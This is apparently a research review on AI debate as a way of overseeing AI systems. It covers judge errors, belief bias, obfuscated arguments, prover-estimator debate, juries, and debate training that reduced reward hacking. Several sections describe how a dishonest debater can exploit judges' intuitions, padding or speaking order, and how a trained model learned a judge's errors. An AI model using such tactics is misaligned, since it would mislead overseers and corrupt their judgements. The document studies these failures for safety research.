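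These rates also give a rough idea of when debate would reward honesty. If a share w of judges start out wrong, the figures from the COVID-19 debates imply that the honest debater wins

(1 − w) × 85% + w × 45%

of the time. This stays above 50% until nearly nine in ten judges start out wrong. With the rates from Carro and colleagues, the limit is a little over seven in ten. Both limits are fairly generous, and on many questions far fewer judges will start out wrong.

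The limits are probably too high for the most misleading questions, though. The calculation assumes that judges who start out wrong are equally easy to correct on every question, but people may be surer of their mistakes on questions that almost everyone gets wrong. Using only the COVID-19 judges who were more than 70% sure of their first answer lowers the limit to a little under seven in ten. At least that many people start out wrong on the marriage puzzle. OpenAI's physics questions may be similar, since the researchers looked for ones that smart judges often got wrong.

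A judge's starting belief evidently matters a great deal, and debate corrects some wrong beliefs but not most. Liu and colleagues studied a different problem in their detective-story experiment, where they changed how a debater argued but kept the underlying evidence the same.

None of the three projects isolates the effect of complexity. In the COVID-19 and technology debates, the truth usually fit in a sentence or two and was no more complicated than the falsehood. In the physics debates, the truth was both hard to explain and hard to believe. To separate complexity from surprise, researchers would need debates about truths that are simple but surprising, such as bananas being berries, and truths that are complicated but expected, such as a train being late for three unrelated reasons.

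## What misleads judges in recorded AI debates

Existing debates give some idea of why judges choose false answers. Two research groups read the debates their judges got wrong and noted the apparent reasons. A third changed how one side argued and measured how much this affected the verdicts.

### Wrong verdicts about science-fiction stories

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had 19 people, most of them student debaters, argue and judge questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. The researchers chose questions that most test readers got wrong when given 45 seconds with the story but all got right when given unlimited time, so the false answers were plausible.

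Judges could question the debaters, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. They were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancy sessions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar study in which copies of GPT-4-Turbo did the arguing. Its 21 human judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies.

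Both groups then tagged each wrong verdict with one or more causes. The table gives the share of wrong verdicts with each tag.

| Apparent cause | Michael, debates | Michael, consultancies | Khan, debates | Khan, consultancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest side used its evidence badly | 46% | 20% | 67% | 13% |
| Judge overlooked a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 20% | 25% | 11% |
| Intuition misled the judge | 29% | 24% | 5% | 3% |
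| Honest side didn't properly answer its opponent | 21% | 0% | 26% | – |
| True answer needed large inferences beyond the text | 4% | 8% | 14% | 4% |
| Session was hard to follow | 4% | 4% | 9% | 1% |
| Judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 52% | – | 74% |

The percentages reported by Michael and colleagues are consistent with judges getting 24 debates and 25 consultancies wrong. Intuition therefore misled the judge in about seven debates and six consultancies. If judges had got those seven debates right, accuracy in debates would have risen from 84% to 89%. Poor use of evidence by the honest debater affected about 11 of the 24 wrongly judged debates.

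These judges had little reason to favour either answer in advance, because the stories were invented and they hadn't read them. In 91% of debates, their initial confidence in either answer was within five points of 50%. By contrast, about half the judges in the technology debates run by Carro and colleagues started with a wrong general belief. The intuitions that misled the judges of the story debates must mostly have come up during the debate. Perhaps they were intuitions about how people behave or how such stories usually go.

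Intuition was a much rarer tag in the later study, appearing in about three of the 57 debates that judges got wrong. One possible reason is that GPT-4-Turbo argued poorly for wrong answers. Khan and colleagues report that their AI debaters often conceded when assigned the wrong answer, which a student debater would be unlikely to do. The two groups also defined the tag differently. Michael's group used it when the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition, while Khan's group used it when the judge relied on one.

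Few judges seem to have been confused by complicated arguments. Michael and colleagues report no significant trouble with the long, uncheckable arguments that made OpenAI's physics debates fail. However, a few quotations can usually settle a question about a story, and their debates revealed only 3.5% of the text on average. Questions that no short quotation can answer would be a harder test of whether judges can recognize complex truths.

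### What tagging can and can't show

The tags help identify problems to fix. Of the 24 debates that judges decided wrongly, six ended after a single round, before either side could answer the other. Two more ended as soon as the judge changed sides, so neither debater could reply to the judge's new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round in both situations.

The tags can't show how much an appeal to intuition raises the risk of a wrong verdict, because nobody tagged the debates that judges got right. Suppose dishonest debaters also appealed to a false intuition in 10% of those 130 debates. Then 20 debates would have included such an appeal, and judges would have got 7 of them wrong, or 35%, compared with 13% of the rest. But if the figure was 29%, the same as in the debates judges got wrong, the appeals made no difference.

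The taggers also knew that each verdict was wrong, and a debater's choice of quotations may look worse after a defeat.

Both studies are now out of date as evidence about AI debaters. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 repeated its own quotations so often that debate (78% correct) did no better than consultancy (80%). Newer systems should be much better at finding the right passage, which would remove many of the most common errors and mean that judges caused a larger share of those that remained. Newer systems should also be better at defending false answers. But Khan and colleagues found that human judges did worse when weaker models debated, so in their setting skill seems to have helped the honest side more.

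### How sure the judges were

Michael and colleagues compared judges' stated confidence with how often they were right. The average gap was 11 percentage points for final verdicts in debates and 17 in consultancies. Debate judges tended to be too cautious when their confidence was below 90%, and were too sure when it was above that. When they were at least 95% confident, they were wrong 12% of the time, more than twice as often as that confidence implies.

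This happened even though the researchers scored and ranked the judges. The score for a debate was

log₂(probability given to the true answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

Under this rule, judges do best on average by reporting what they believe, but mild overconfidence loses them few points. Someone who is right 88% of the time can expect −0.53 points by saying 88% and −0.58 by saying 95%, a difference about equal to the deduction for one extra round. Judges also seem to have stopped too soon to maximize their scores. At 90% confidence, another round is worth the deduction if it would raise the judge's confidence to 92%.

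In Khan and colleagues' study, judges were underconfident in debates. The study capped their stated confidence at 95%, so they had less room to make the error that Michael's group found at the top of the scale. In debates without questions from the judge, 65% of verdicts had at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. On questions like the study's, developers could reasonably use judges' confidence to decide which verdicts to keep.

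### Changing the style of one side

Liu and colleagues tested whether style can mislead judges. They had 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective story. One side accused the true culprit and the other an innocent suspect, and the judges never saw the story. In most debates, one side argued in a style meant to exploit a known bias. It used technical language, extra length or flawed reasoning, or kept returning to an early claim. This was sometimes the true side and sometimes the false one, so the researchers could separate the effect of style from the effect of being right.

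The overall shift towards the altered side was 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), which is half the difference between the last two rows of this table.

| Side with the altered style | People | Chose the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72 | 71% |
| First speaker | 148 | 67% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 50% |

The second speaker gained 21 points from the altered style, but the first speaker gained nothing. Liu and colleagues assume in their statistical model that both sides benefit equally in terms of odds. That may still be true, because the top row covers only 72 people, so the 71% could easily be ten points too high or too low.

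The researchers had also screened the altered debates, keeping only those that moved at least one of six AI judges towards the altered side and none away. The 8.6 points therefore come from speeches that had already swayed at least one AI judge, and an unscreened speech in the same style might have less effect. Still, the screening resembles what could happen in training, where a debater learns from an AI judge and people see the result later.

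The styles were probably also more effective than they would be in a real debate, because the other side's speeches stayed the same and no opponent could reply to the changes. In a real debate, the honest side could point out that an argument was flawed or that a technical term added nothing.

Judges got only about 51% of debates right even when no speeches were altered. They couldn't ask questions, and each side made just three short speeches. The truth doesn't seem to have been counterintuitive, since for all four stories, readers of the full text on a mystery website accused the true culprit more often than any other character. The debates evidently didn't convey what made the culprit easy to suspect.

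A small advantage from style matters most when judges can barely tell who is right. In Liu and colleagues' model, the altered style multiplies the odds of winning by 1.44. If the false side used it, a judge who would otherwise be right 52% of the time would drop to 43%, but one who would be right 84% of the time would drop to 78%.

People were poor at noticing the styles. They reported biased arguing in 55% of the altered debates and 49% of the unaltered ones. Only 30% identified the altered side, and they chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Spotting the style may have protected them, but the researchers asked about bias after the verdict, and people may be reluctant to call the side they have just chosen biased. Familiarity with a particular bias made no difference. Confidence was not a useful guide here either, because people who gave the top two ratings on a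 seven-point scale were right less than half the time.

Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues suggest that directing judges to such evidence might help, but this is uncertain. In one story, a necklace disappears from a bedroom during a party. The case against the thief includes marks that her high heels could have left in the carpet. The case against an innocent colonel includes his large coat pockets, although the hostess had hung up his coat when he arrived. Of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence, 29 were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. But judges who accused the thief for other reasons would naturally mention the heel marks too. In the story about a missing quarterback, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest.

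### Speaking first

Judges' accuracy varied more with speaking order than with style. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the unaltered debates, the figures were 75% and 32%.

In Liu and colleagues' study, the true side opened in two stories and replied in the other two. They treat the order as balanced, but it never changed within a story, so the gap could reflect differences between the stories. Among the 242 people whose explanations they analysed, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the stories where the true side opened, and 51% and 29% in the others. So the first speaker did clearly better in three stories and about as well as the second speaker in the fourth. If order had no effect and each side were equally likely to have the more convincing case, the first speaker would have it in at least three of the four stories about 31% of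 the time.

Some evidence suggests that speaking order did matter. The six AI judges chose the first speaker in only 9 of their 24 verdicts on the unaltered debates, so the first speaker's case wasn't obviously stronger (unless those models favor whoever speaks second). In one story, 1,161 website readers thought the true culprit was guilty and only 190 thought the innocent rival was, yet debate judges split about evenly when the side accusing the true culprit spoke second.

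The studies of science-fiction stories avoided much of this problem. Michael and colleagues had both debaters write their opening statements at the same time so that neither could frame the question for the other. Khan and colleagues had them write simultaneously in every round, and their human judges showed little preference for either position. In group discussions among AI models, those that spoke first also had more influence on the final answer, according to *When Order Matters* (2026).

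Developers can deal with an order effect quite easily by having debaters write simultaneously, or by showing each debate in one order to some judges and in the reverse order to others. If they only randomise who speaks first, the effect will make verdicts noisier but won't systematically favour lies.

### Longer and more technical speeches

None of the four styles had a statistically significant effect by itself, and the researchers found no evidence that the effects differed.

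| Style | Shift towards the side using it (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Extra length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Returning to an early claim | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Technical language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Flawed reasoning | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

The estimates suggest that longer speeches and more technical speeches gain votes. Under a simple account based on fluency, they should lose votes because they are harder to read. The intervals are wide enough to include no effect or a small loss, so the estimates don't refute that account, but they don't support the idea that the plainer speech wins.

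Length and difficulty may be less closely linked than they seem. Khan and colleagues asked their judges about this, and nine of the 16 who replied said longer arguments were easier to judge, while six saw no difference. A longer speech can include a step in the argument that a short one leaves out. Liu and colleagues' longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so judges may have responded to that reason rather than the length. Technical language may make a speaker sound like an expert, as irrelevant neuroscience can when added to an explanation, and that impression could outweigh the extra effort of reading.

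An honest debater with a complicated answer may therefore lose fewer votes by explaining it at length than fluency research suggests. But a dishonest debater can pad a simple falsehood just as easily. Length more clearly misleads AI judges. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo preferred longer arguments even when they were worse, so they imposed strict word limits.

None of these studies measured how easy the speeches were to read. Researchers could lengthen one side's speeches without adding reasons, ask some readers how easy each speech felt to read, and have others judge the debates. If the longer speeches felt harder to read but still won votes, ease of reading would matter less in debates than it does for single statements.

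## What systematic judge errors do to debate

Debate can still work despite many judge mistakes if they are random. Mistakes that regularly favour the same kind of answer do more damage, because training then teaches debaters to give that kind of answer.

### Starting odds and the weight of arguments

Suppose a judge gives the true answer a 20% chance of being right, so the odds for the truth are 1 to 4. By Bayes' theorem, each argument multiplies the odds by some factor. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, which gives a simple model of a verdict:

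log-odds after the debate = log-odds before + net weight of the arguments

The net weight is the weight of the honest debater's arguments minus the weight of the dishonest debater's. The judge picks the truth if the net weight plus the judge's starting log-odds for the truth is above zero, so a judge who starts out giving the truth a 20% chance needs arguments that together favour it by more than 4 to 1.

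| Starting belief in the truth | Arguments must favour the truth by more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 40% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 20% | 4 to 1 |
| 10% | 9 to 1 |

An honest debater can therefore have the better arguments and still lose. Suppose the honest debater's case favours the truth by 6 to 1 and the opponent's reply favours the falsehood by 2 to 1. Together, the arguments favour the truth by 3 to 1. A judge who initially gave the truth a 20% chance would end at odds of 3 to 4, or 43%, and pick the falsehood.

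This judge may be reasonable. If the intuitive answer is right on 80% of similar questions, 20% is the correct starting probability for the other answer, and the honest debater has a harder job when the intuitive answer is wrong. But Edwards and Smith found that people also tend to underrate arguments that conflict with their beliefs. If the judge gives the net weight of the arguments only half its proper value, the arguments have to favour the truth by more than 16 to 1, instead of 4 to 1, before the judge thinks it more likely than not.

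### Why more debates don't remove a bias

Real judges also misread sentences and lose concentration. We can add this to the model as a random error that is equally likely to push the total up or down. Random errors make verdicts less consistent, but they don't change which side the judge favours. The honest debater still wins more than half the time if the total without the error is above zero, and less than half the time if it is below zero.

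Suppose the honest debater wins 60% of debates on some kind of question. In 1,000 debates it wins about 600, give or take 15, so training rewards honesty despite some 400 wrong verdicts. If the truth is counterintuitive and the honest debater wins only 40%, it still has a 17% chance of winning more than half of ten debates by luck. But it has practically no chance of winning more than half of 1,000, because the judges' bias doesn't average out over many debates. Training then rewards lying.

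A good overall average can hide this. Say the truth is intuitive on 80% of questions, where the honest debater wins 90% of the time, and counterintuitive on the rest, where it wins 40%. A debater who always argues for the truth wins

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

of debates, which looks healthy. But a debater who can recognise the counterintuitive questions and argues for the falsehood on those wins

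0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%

Training rewards the debater for appealing to the judge's bias. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect that the mistakes left after training on human approval will mainly be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

### What the proofs assume about the judge

The main theoretical results on debate assume a judge without such a bias. In the theorem by Irving and colleagues, the judge is an algorithm that always gets the final step right, and both debaters play perfectly.

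In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) consider a judge with limited patience. In their simplest model, the debaters know everything about the world and take turns revealing facts. The judge can check a fact, so a debater gains nothing by lying about one. The judge starts with the correct probabilities and updates them correctly, but looks at only a fixed number of facts. Each debater does better the closer its answer is to the judge's final belief. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if the winning answer is always the true one when both sides play as well as possible.

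Even this ideal judge, who has no bias, can fail when the truth is so complex that no short selection of facts is informative enough. For example, if ten fair coins are tossed, the debate might be about whether the number of heads is odd, with a judge who will look at only four coins. Whichever four the debaters reveal, the chance of an odd number is still 50%, so the best answer for both debaters is "50%", whatever the coins show. If the question were only about the first coin, revealing that coin would settle it.

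This model doesn't cover judges who start with a wrong belief. Such a judge could update perfectly on every fact and still favor the wrong answer, as in the 43% example.

### Narrowing the dispute

Debaters can avoid a judge's bad intuition about a large question by narrowing the dispute to a smaller one. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. One debater says a lemma on page 1,729 is the first mistake. The other defends it, and they continue until the dispute is about a single inference. The judge may be able to check that inference without knowing what all the terms mean.

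In the log-odds model, narrowing replaces the judge's starting belief about the large question with their starting belief about the small one. If the judge starts at 20% on the correct answer to the large question and 95% on the correct answer to the small one, the honest debater moves from a losing position to a very strong one. But if the judge starts at 20% on the small question too, the honest debater gains nothing. This could easily happen in the ice cube debate, which might narrow to whether the total volume under water changes when the air escapes. A judge who thinks the water rises will probably get that wrong too.

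Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, expect this to happen often in research on AI safety. One of their examples is deciding how relevant an experiment on one AI model is to the safety of another. Experts may disagree about that no matter how finely the debaters divide the question. Dividing it still helps if people judge the parts more accurately than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues say nobody knows how often that is true in this field.

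Many questions also require the judge to combine several pieces of evidence. Adding up their weights is correct only if each piece contributes something new. Suppose ten papers each favour a conclusion by 2 to 1. If they are independent, together they favour it by about 1,000 to 1 (2¹⁰). If they all depend on the same doubtful assumption, they may favour it by little more than 2 to 1. A dishonest debater could present the ten papers as independent while saying only true things about each one. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing debate methods have no satisfactory way to handle this.

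### Arguments too long to check

Narrowing also requires the honest debater to know where the mistake is. In OpenAI's physics debates, dishonest debaters could make long arguments in which neither debater knew where the mistake was. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. The honest debater can then say only that some step must be wrong, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound.

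The model shows what a judge falls back on. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, and that if its conclusion is false, exactly one step is wrong. The judge checks ten steps at random and finds nothing. That would happen for certain with a sound argument and 90% of the time with a flawed one, so the odds that the argument is sound rise by a factor of only

1 / 0.9 = 1.11

A judge who was 80% sure of an intuitive falsehood is now 82% sure. A judge who gave a counterintuitive truth a 20% chance gives it 22% after checking an equally long and sound argument for it. The debate has hardly changed either belief. Complexity can therefore keep a judge from rejecting a falsehood, especially one the judge already finds plausible.

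This problem doesn't arise in the original theory because it assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power and so would always find the flaw. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent who has far more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For a large computer program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

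Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to avoid writing everything out by giving the debaters different jobs.

1. The prover, Alice, answers the question and divides her argument into smaller claims.
2. The estimator, Bob, says how likely each claim is to be true.
3. Alice picks a claim and says whether Bob's figure for it is too high, too low or about right.
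4. They repeat the process on that claim, until it is small enough for a person to judge.

Alice gains when she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and she gains more from larger errors. Bob therefore doesn't need to find the flaw, just as a code reviewer can see that a program needs more tests without finding a bug. Suppose Alice divides a false argument into ten claims, one of them false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. The claim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his estimate is off by at most 1 point, and she gains very little.

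Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, with computation comparable to hers. (Their 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier one.) An honest Alice can win too, but only if she finds a *stable* argument, in which small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the conclusion. They give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies have found effective. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, so a 1% doubt about each of them creates at most a 4% doubt about the majority. By contrast, in a proof with 30 essential steps, a 1% doubt about each can create a 30% doubt about the conclusion.

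This protects the judge from complex falsehoods, but it also excludes some complex truths. If the only good argument for a true answer is delicate, Alice loses, because the judge can't distinguish it from a delicate argument for a false answer. The proof also assumes the person's judgement at the last step is correct, so a systematic error there would still affect the result. AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* calls for trials of the method with human participants, because nobody had tested it empirically when the institute wrote the agenda.

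### What a jury can fix

Irving and colleagues suggest that a majority vote of several judges might reduce belief bias. Voting reduces random error, but it amplifies an error that most of the judges make. The table shows how often the majority is right if the judges decide independently.

| Judges | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
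| 7 | 71% | 29% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |

If seven judges are each right 40% of the time, the majority verdict is right only 29% of the time. Adding judges makes this worse, for the same reason that adding debates does.

A jury can raise average accuracy while lowering it on counterintuitive questions, which matter most here. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time on three-quarters of questions and 30% of the time on the rest, where the truth is counterintuitive. A single judge is then right 60% of the time overall. A jury of seven raises accuracy to 87% on the ordinary questions but lowers it to 13% on the counterintuitive ones, for an average of 69%. Developers who saw only the averages would think the jury had worked. The groups of three in the technology debates also gained from voting, but mostly when their members started with the right general belief.

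In this example, the judges' errors are *correlated*, because they tend to be wrong about the same questions. Correlation reduces how much voting can improve accuracy, and it can be very strong among AI judges. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, had small language models mark answers to test questions, given the correct answers. The best judges were right about 89% of the time. If three such judges made independent errors, the majority would be right about 97% of the time, but voting actually improved accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points.

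Mixing people with AI systems should help more, because they make somewhat different mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe actions by AI systems. On a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, the correlation was 0.60 between two AI models and 0.41 between people and a model. Majority votes of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and one of the models was right 65.3% of the time. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on about

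37.5% × 34.7% = 13%

of the questions. They were both wrong on 22%. That still left many questions on which only one of them was wrong, and someone who always knew which to trust would have been right 78% of the time. But none of the methods that Shi and colleagues tried for choosing between them did better on average than simply using the better of the two.

Help from an AI system also made people's errors more like the system's. In one condition, people saw three possible answers from a model, each with a short reason. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, but it fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions the model got wrong when it answered alone. Unlike in a debate, no opponent argued against the model. Still, the result suggests that a jury whose members all read the same AI-written arguments may be less independent than its size implies.

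### What training with debate has shown

Researchers have recently begun to train AI systems through debate and test how well debate works as a source of rewards. The judges in these experiments were AI models, so the results don't show how human intuition would affect training.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* studies the rewards a judge would give, without training a model on them. A stronger model solved programming or logic problems, and a weaker one judged whether its solutions were correct. In some conditions, a critic first said whether it agreed with the solution and why. The critic made the judge's verdicts clearly more accurate in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, the share of incorrect solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Further rounds of argument after the critic's opening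 brought no measurable improvement.

Two conditions were present in the three successful pairs and absent in the others. The critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the second condition fits the log-odds model well, because an objection that the judge doesn't check carries little weight, however good it is.

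In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style maths problems. The rewards came from a weaker judge model that stayed fixed throughout training. In ordinary training, the judge saw only the solution. In debate training, Gemini also learned to write critiques, and it earned a higher reward for a critique when the judge rejected the solution.

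| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers, a gain of only about two percentage points. Afterwards, without a critic, the rewards kept rising while accuracy fell, as one would expect if the system was learning the judge's systematic errors. With a critic, the judge continued to distinguish right from wrong solutions about as well as before, and accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability may matter more than the initial gain, because developers can't see when accuracy peaks on tasks without an answer key, so they need a method whose accuracy doesn't decline afterwards.

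The training also seems to have rewarded honesty. When the researchers told the system to give wrong answers, it did so at first, but training brought its accuracy back to a similar peak. The model predicts this result when the judge favours the truth more often than not.

Other results were less encouraging. In early trials without a word limit, the critic soon won almost every debate, so the researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. A short limit may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake, which would handicap an honest debater defending a complex truth. In another test, they trained the critic using the correct answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest the judge may have been too hard to sway or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from. Human judges with strong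 intuitions could cause the same problem.

Maths also suits debate because a critic can point to a line of working and the judge can check it. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder to recognise on questions without a clear correct answer.

### Studying the judges

Better AI debaters won't remove a systematic error in the judge, so somebody has to find out which errors people make. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, argue that researchers have neglected this. People choose training data, state preferences, audit AI systems and oversee them at work, but few studies have examined how good their judgements are at each stage. The paper names five bottlenecks:

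- People's judgements are biased and depend on context.
- People hold different values.
- They have limited attention and can judge only so much.
- They have trouble reasoning about what would have happened otherwise.
- They can't easily check work that is beyond their expertise.

Random and systematic errors call for different remedies. If judges make random slips because they are tired, hiring more judges helps, because the slips can be outvoted or averaged out. Correcting a bias that judges share requires changing their information, their training or the question they answer. AISI wants experiments on changes such as giving judges more time to reflect, letting them talk to each other, letting them question the AI system, and giving more weight to confident judges. Giving confident judges more weight would backfire if people were most confident in their intuitive mistakes.

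Another question in the agenda is whether small changes to the material judges see produce large changes in their verdicts. Researchers can test this without knowing the right answers, but they need those answers to measure a bias. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that are easy for an expert and hard for everyone else, so the expert's answer can serve as the truth. When the truth is counterintuitive, researchers could then measure how far judges start from the expert's answer and how much a good argument moves them, which are the two quantities in the log-odds model.
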